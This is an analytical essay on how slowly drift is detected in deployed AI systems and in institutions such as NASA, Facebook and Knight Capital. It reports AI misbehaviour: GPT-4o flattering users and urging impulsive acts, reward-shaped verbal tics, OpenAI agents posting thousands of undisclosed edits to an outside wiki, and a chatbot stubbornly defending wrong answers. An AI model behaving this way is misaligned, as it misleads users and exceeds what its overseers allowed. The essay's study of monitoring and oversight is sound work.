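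To reduce approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act alone, and having it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it all together. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and its overseer has 100 minutes to review them, or 30 seconds each. If written limits and automatic checks can settle 180 of the requests, the overseer has five minutes for each of the remaining 20. The overseer should still sample the 180, because slow drift could go unnoticed there.

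The company can test reviewers directly by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Software already tests baggage screeners this way by inserting images of forbidden objects into X-rays of real bags. The company must plant enough errors to tell a real decline from chance. If it plants 20 a month, a reviewer who catches 90% on average will catch 16 or fewer about one month in eight by chance, so a single poor month is weak evidence of a decline. The planted errors should also resemble the drift that the company fears, because a reviewer who notices an absurd mistake immediately may still pass a clip that is only slightly worse than last year's.

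Companies could also track how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may have become either careless or more skilled, and planting errors for them to catch can help to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law. For example, a reviewer whose manager tracks time spent on each review can leave the page open without reading it.

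Other remedies change the job itself. Helton and Russell (2015) found that rest helped people stay alert in laboratory watching tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks for people who supervise agents. They also want organisations to separate the reviewer from anyone who gains when the agent's work passes, and to stop rewarding the number of approvals. Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, which helps because a reviewer who has become careless is unlikely to ask for a replacement.

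## Incident reports from deployed AI systems

When a company releases an AI system to the public, nobody has a list of the system's faults, as somebody would if an employer had planted them for a reviewer to catch. The company may first hear of a fault from its users. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have published accounts of several such incidents, with enough dates to estimate how long parts of each response took.

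### OpenAI's goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. They found that, since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%.

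OpenAI does not give the earlier rate, but an increase of 175% means the later rate was 2.75 times as high. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, about one in 3,600 did afterwards, and few users would have noticed the difference. But a count across a million answers would have found about 275 mentions instead of 100, far more than chance could explain. The change was easy to detect by counting that word, but it was hard to think of doing so.

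Staff did not find the figures especially alarming. They investigated again after GPT-5.4, when they and their users noticed a bigger rise, and this time they found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to use language playfully and avoid self-seriousness. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

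Together these figures mean that Nerdy answers mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers to people who were not using the Nerdy personality. An occasional goblin arguably served that personality's purpose, since its instructions asked for playfulness. It served no purpose for someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet, and nobody at OpenAI had approved the spread of goblins beyond Nerdy.

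The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward tended to score the answers with the creature words higher. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour them only about once in 75 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the datasets overlapped a great deal.

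### How the habit spread

The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. This fits with Nerdy's large share of all goblin mentions, because if both rates triple, the Nerdy rate is still 78 times the other.

OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a habit further. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers then use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes even more likely to mention goblins. When staff searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

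Even a modest preference can have a large effect in such a loop. Suppose that one practice answer in 100 mentions a goblin, that developers are twice as likely to keep such an answer as any other, and that the next model learns to write like the answers they kept. Over four rounds, the share of answers with goblins rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7% and 14%. Real developers mix in other examples, which slows the rise. If the developers removed this preference after the fourth round, the share would stop rising but stay at 14%, because the next model would still learn from answers that mention goblins. To lower the share, they would also have to clean up the examples.

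OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

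Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction. A repair to the training process doesn't change models that people already use, so the "taking effect" stage of a response can last until the next model is ready. The repair may also come too late for a model that is already in training.

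OpenAI's explanation is convincing but not conclusive. Several pieces of evidence support it, including the concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses, the reward's preference for them and the contaminated examples. OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins.

The repair also required some judgement, because most mentions of frogs in the training examples turned out to be legitimate. A filter that removed them all would have damaged answers about ponds. For this reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend tracking both the share of answers that contain a given expression, which a computer can count, and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. The first share might be similar for frogs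 and goblins, but the second would be much higher for goblins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious change within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

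The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when developers tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests could not have revealed this, because a reward signal that withstands each change alone can still fail when the changes are combined.

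Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might try to do. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those for the old one. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for its models' behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. Staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

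The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it used some of the same evidence as the training. Developers had begun to reward the model for pleasing users, then judged the result by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. One of Gilbert and colleagues' oversight metrics would have been a more independent check.

Later research confirms that users' approval can be misleading here. Wu and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that 11 language models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet participants rated the validating assistants higher. Standard benchmarks can also miss such a change. Wu and colleagues report that when Ibrahim and colleagues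 trained five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while benchmark scores held steady.

Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk with the new model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". In this case, some of these expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The results from tests and users were good, and OpenAI released the update despite these concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

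In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting test results overrule testers' vibe checks. This is hard to dispute in hindsight, but one case does not show how much weight testers' unease deserves. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all good updates, always following their judgement would block far too many. A company could find out by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what happened afterwards. It could also delay an update for a few days while testers worked out what was bothering them.

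### Five days to a full rollback

OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

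The previous version still existed, so staff could restore it before they understood the cause. They were still investigating when they published their longer account on 2 May. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a five-day response left time for many conversations. Restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

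OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had less reason to connect the model's new manner with a new version.

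After these changes, the company still needed user complaints to find problems. Seven months later, complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner led the company to investigate, and so to count how often the model mentioned goblins.

### Faults that looked like drift in Claude

In early August 2025, some of Claude's users reported that its answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the complaints it always receives, but as they grew more frequent and persistent, it opened an investigation in late August. It eventually found three separate faults, which it described in September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The faults were in the systems that deliver Claude's answers, so retraining the model would not have helped. From outside, they looked like drift because quality seemed to decline for weeks for no obvious reason.

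The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Engineers released a fix on 4 September. By 16 September the fix had reached Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud platform, but not all of Amazon's.

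About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, although the fault initially affected fewer than 1% of requests. Even if each message had only an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once. In practice, later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so the chances were not independent. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others had none, so their reports seemed contradictory.

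The second fault began on 25 August and sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Eight days later, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it.

The third fault was in how Claude picks its next word from a list of likely candidates. A fast, approximate method of making that list occasionally left out the most likely word. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related error, and the workaround happened to hide this one too. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and the hidden fault appeared. Bainbridge had warned that automatic controllers can hide faults in the same way.

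Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

A company can separate the two explanations by running the stored model on a setup known to work. If the answers are good there but bad in the live service, the fault is in the delivery. Outsiders usually can't run this test, and they may not even be able to identify the version from the model's name. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced a model with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. They advise anyone who tests a model to record the exact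 version, the settings and the time.

### Comparing the lags

The first table gives the dates for the goblins, the sycophantic update and Anthropic's first fault, though the companies did not date every stage precisely.

| Case | Begins | First sign | Recognition | Cause found | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | By mid-March 2026, after GPT-5.4 | By 29 April 2026 | Mid-March (Nerdy retired) | Mid-March in GPT-5.4; incomplete in GPT-5.5 |
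| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Release on 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | 27 April | Early assessment by 2 May | 27 April (prompt); 28 April (rollback) | 29 April |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August | By 4 September | 4 September | 16 September on most platforms |

| Lag | Goblins | Sycophantic GPT-4o | Misrouted Claude requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to recognition | About four months or more | 3 days | About three weeks |
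| Recognition to first action | Not dated | Less than a day | About a week |
| Start to full effect | More than five months | 5 days | Six weeks or more |

The lags depend on the choice of dates. OpenAI measured the rise in goblins in November, but staff did not decide then that it needed correcting, and they did not look for its source until GPT-5.4. Most of the delay therefore came between noticing the change and deciding to correct it. Dating recognition to November would reduce the first lag to a few weeks at most. The three-day lag for GPT-4o is counted from the update's release. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so any slower drift before April would make that lag longer.

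Recognition was fastest for the single update that changed the model's manner most obviously, and slowest for a habit that grew over several versions. This would be expected from control charts, which detect large, sudden shifts sooner than gradual ones, but the three cases differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

These incidents also suggest that slow detection can make drift harder to correct, even when the drift does no damage of its own, because a later rollback discards more improvements. OpenAI could easily restore the old GPT-4o because it was only a few days out of date. By the time staff understood the goblin habit, going back to a model without it would have meant giving up everything the company had improved since GPT-5.1 or earlier.

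### Looking for faults in everyday use

Users helped reveal the problem in all three cases, but companies can also search for problems themselves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. These "AI judges" look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it. They group the problems they find by theme.

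In one conversation, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it had been centred. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and defended its answer each time the user questioned it. Another user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the program deleted entire rows. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Each question would have been harmless alone, but the judge identified the pattern. Sheahan reports that some users seemed unaware that anything was wrong.

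Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. They are a good place to start looking, but most violations may be in other conversations. Suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. Searching only the first group would then cover about 18% of all violations.

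Such a search would also tend to miss sycophancy, since flattery usually improves people's mood, at least for a while. It would find few mentions of goblins, too. The AI judges rated GPT-5.1 clearly better than GPT-5 at following instructions and keeping a conversation flowing. That may well be right, but GPT-5.1 also made mentions of goblins 175% more common. To find problems that people enjoy or do not mind, OpenAI would also have to review a random sample of ordinary conversations.

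More capable AI judges did better on a set of test conversations. GPT-5 agreed more closely with human experts about the severity of problems than the older models o3 and o1 did, and it found more real problems with fewer false alarms. Companies could therefore recheck old conversations whenever a better judge becomes available, much as EleutherAI suggested for old models.

A company that monitors its own use of a model can find problems before the public encounters them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, paused access to the model and used what they learned to build new tests.

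Long tasks give a model more chances to do something unwanted, which helps to explain how short tests can miss a problem. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 0.5% in a 50-step test and about 39% in a 5,000-step job. A trial inside the company can reveal such rare actions while few people depend on the model and staff can still withdraw it easily.

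### Which incidents become public

Companies write most of these accounts and decide which incidents to describe. OpenAI explained the goblins only after others had begun to talk about them. Willison (2026) had quoted the Codex instruction the day before, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggested that public discussion had prompted the explanation.

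In September 2026, outside researchers revealed an incident that OpenAI had not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for reporting such behaviour, with six initial reports.

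Like the laboratory tests, the published cases are a poor guide to how common drift is. They also make detection look faster than it is, because a company can report only the drift it has noticed. Suppose half of all cases take a month to notice and the other half take five years. An analyst who collected every report during the first year would calculate an average lag of one month, when the true average is about two and a half years.

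Some kinds of drift are also much easier to notice than others. Mentions of goblins are conspicuous, funny and easy to count. If a chatbot became slightly more willing to agree that a user should leave a job or stop speaking to a relative, no single word would reveal the change. As Wu and colleagues point out, counting phrases measures only surface language, while detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

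That takes far more work. Suppose a chatbot endorses 10% of the bad plans that people bring to it, and an update raises this to 15%. Reviewers would have to judge about 680 such conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to recognise bad plans and apply the same standard throughout.

Automatic judges can reduce the labour. Anthropic runs about 4,000 automated investigations of each model and scores it for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. According to Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, 1.77. Such an average could hide a serious decline in one kind of conversation, such as advice to people in distress, if the model improved slightly in all the others.

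## Case studies of institutions that drifted

The chatbots in these incidents were a few years old at most. Government offices, space agencies and stockbrokers have worked to rules and targets for much longer, and after some of their worst failures official inquiries published the memos, test results and testimony. We can often tell from these records who noticed a problem, when, and why they carried on.

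### When following the rules becomes the aim

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Merton (1957) explained how an office can defeat its own purpose while its staff do exactly what the rules require. He called this the *displacement of goals*. An organisation needs predictable behaviour, so it trains its staff to follow the rules and rewards them for doing so. It encourages a stronger attachment to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

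Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted US citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials counted his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition as an absence. They explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would mean ruling on an international question outside their authority. This reason is not absurd, so the case also shows how hard it can be to tell a displaced goal from proper caution.

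Merton thought staff seldom fully recognise the problem because the rules mean too much to them. Their clients notice sooner, but someone who needs citizenship papers cannot go elsewhere the way a company's dissatisfied customer can. Merton gave examples but no counts, so his essay explains how goals can be displaced but not how often this happens.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, traced the problem back to 1977.

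| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened when it should have closed | A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable"; Thiokol disagreed |
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint, then waived its requirement for a working backup |
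| February 1984 | Damage to two more rings | Managers accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | After a cold launch, gas had passed a primary ring and heated its backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA imposed a launch constraint, which the project manager then waived for every flight |

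The space shuttle's original design assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings in its booster rockets. After nine years of tests and flights, managers were treating burned rings as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the term *normalisation of deviance* for this in a 1996 book, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

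Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explained why the warnings seemed much less alarming at the time than in hindsight. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, noted that the cold launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. This chronological record is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments that standards can shift inside an organisation, though it covers only one agency.

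The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. Challenger's last flight came after 24 successful shuttle missions, but even if the shuttle failed on one flight in 20, it would have had a 29% chance of completing 24 in a row.

NASA also had better evidence than it used. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F. The night before, managers had looked at the temperatures of only the flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

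One of the safety checks made matters worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to test the seals, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. When NASA raised the air pressure to make the test more reliable, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56%. It rose to 88% after NASA increased the pressure again. Engineers at both organisations knew this, but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the seals had passed.

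The inquiries disagree about how much NASA's leaders knew. The Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Vaughan maintains that everyone at the agency knew about the problem, and that the important question is how they judged the risk. Both accounts fit the handling of one briefing in February 1985. Thiokol's 18-page analysis, which discussed the cold, reached the top-level review as a single page that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Senior reviewers depended on summaries by the engineers and managers whose judgement they were reviewing, so information could be lost without anyone hiding it.

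In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and managers had grown used to it. NASA had made many changes after Challenger, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they checked, and later budget cuts removed safety staff again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* predicted that NASA would resist its recommendations too. The board found the same organisational causes as Vaughan had, but she worked on its staff, so its findings don't independently confirm hers.

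### Work that slides towards an accident

NASA had launch dates to meet and a budget to defend. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how such pressures can move an organisation towards an accident without anyone choosing to take the risk. It pictures work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, staff have too much to do beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. As managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, people keep trying small variations, and the ones that last tend to bring the work closer to the unsafe boundary.

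Several layers of protection can hide drift. Suppose a job has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100, and an accident happens only if all three fail. The risk is one in a million. If the staff gradually stop using two of them, the risk rises to one in 100. Accidents would still be rare enough for the staff to conclude that the shortcuts were harmless.

The people involved may also work in different places. Rasmussen studied the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 and found that separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetables had together made it unsafe. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see the combined effect.

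Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For the ferry, this might mean showing the crew how stable the ship was with its current load. Rules written from above often come too late. He reports that US regulators typically took six to ten years to develop detailed ones.

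*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the account into a computer simulation. The simulation reproduces the slide towards the boundary but, like the simulations of AI systems, can't show that real organisations behave this way.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said the change was meant to make time on Facebook better for people's well-being, and he expected them to spend less time there. Engineers turned the idea into a score called MSI, which Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how close the people were. Without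 those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes and 20 long, angry comments would earn 610.

In autumn 2018, less than a year after Facebook changed its ranking, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned the company that the new ranking was rewarding divisive posts. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 an internal report described how European political parties were adapting. One party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

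Facebook corrected the problem in pieces. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but mainly for civic and health topics. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to tests but did not want to launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a colleague's notes. In September 2020 the company cut the value of the angry emoji to zero. The *Washington Post* later reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. In August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original change, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

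The researchers noticed the problem fairly quickly, so deciding what to do took up most of the response time. The decision was harder because managers judged proposed corrections by MSI, the score that needed correcting. Any remedy that reduced angry comments would lower MSI and look like a loss.

Facebook disputed how much harm the ranking had done. A spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to find and limit such abuses. Facebook could also point out that it had accepted some loss of use, since it reported in January 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours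 a day.

An experiment around the 2020 US election gives the company some support. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users saw fewer uncivil posts but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment could not test the effect on parties and publishers, because they were still writing for everyone else's ranked feed.

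### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital had less than an hour to respond to a fault. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers had moved the code that tracked when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the old function's switch, so orders that reached the eighth server started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

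Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades in roughly 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the trading within about a second.

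Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. Rollback is usually a good emergency measure, but it can fail when the rest of the system has changed. Here the incoming orders already carried the new signal, which the old code misread. Disconnecting from the market would have been safer, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

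Knight's protection had been weakening for years, although a software error of this kind is not drift in an optimisation process. The company had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

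### What trading halts can do

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, without first establishing why. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Because these limits are set in advance, nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is justified. Traders can use the time to check the news and their own systems, and buyers have a chance to come forward.

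Trading halts have a mixed record. In October 1997, under an earlier version of the rule, trading stopped for half an hour, and when it resumed prices fell so fast that the market closed early. In March 2020, a 7% fall halted trading on four days. Prices fell further after three of those halts but never reached the next threshold. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members had helped to design the system, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

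China's experience with trading halts was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. Falling prices triggered both on the first trading day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had good reason to sell before the market shut. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and it means that a badly placed halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to interrupt.

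Very short pauses can work when computers do most of the trading. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, one exchange automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. The pause left little time for human judgement but was long enough for other orders to arrive. None of these market-wide rules would have stopped Knight, because the index hardly moved that day.

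### Institutions that need people less

The institutions in these cases still depended on people who could leave, vote, sue or refuse to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence. Companies serve human needs partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use them. People could then lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

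The paper extends the argument to culture, where AI may come to produce much of what people read and watch, and may even keep them company. It also warns that the losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws may make it harder for people to recover their share of the economy. This would be a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, because people would lose the power to correct the drift while still gathering evidence of it.

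A common objection is that people would have capable AI advisers of their own, which, if loyal, could warn them early and help them organise. Kulveit replied in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that people tend to answer a worry about one institution by relying on another. They expect the state to correct the economy and voters to correct the state, although AI may be weakening all of these at once. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that good advice would fail. Facebook's researchers gave good advice and had only partial success, while NASA's engineers had less. In both cases the people who received the advice had their own reasons to continue, which voters might not have.

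Critics also point out that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in many democracies treat them well because they vote and have legal claims. Shareholders don't have to work for the companies they own. These are strong counterexamples to the claim that influence always depends on labour. They are less reassuring about a world where hardly anyone works, because pensioners live in states that still depend on other citizens.

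The nearest historical evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Some political scientists have argued that governments with oil money need less tax from their citizens and so become less accountable to them. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to promote authoritarian rule, though other researchers dispute this result. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. The outcome may depend on how strong such institutions are before the money arrives, which would be a reason to strengthen them early. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a plausible route to a serious loss of control, but nobody has yet measured how fast, if at all, institutions are moving along it.

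### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators study Challenger because it was lost. If 80% of large organisations tolerate recurring faults, and doing so does no harm, then about 80% of those that suffer disasters will still have tolerated them. To learn whether tolerating faults raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how many organisations tolerated similar faults for years without an accident.

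Hindsight adds to the problem. As Vaughan acknowledges, an inquiry into Columbia naturally concentrates on the reforms that failed after Challenger and overlooks the mistakes those reforms prevented. Rasmussen's account is also hard to test, because a company that has an accident is said to have crossed the boundary, while one that has none can always be said not to have reached it yet. Researchers could avoid this by defining the boundary beforehand and measuring a company's distance from it over time.

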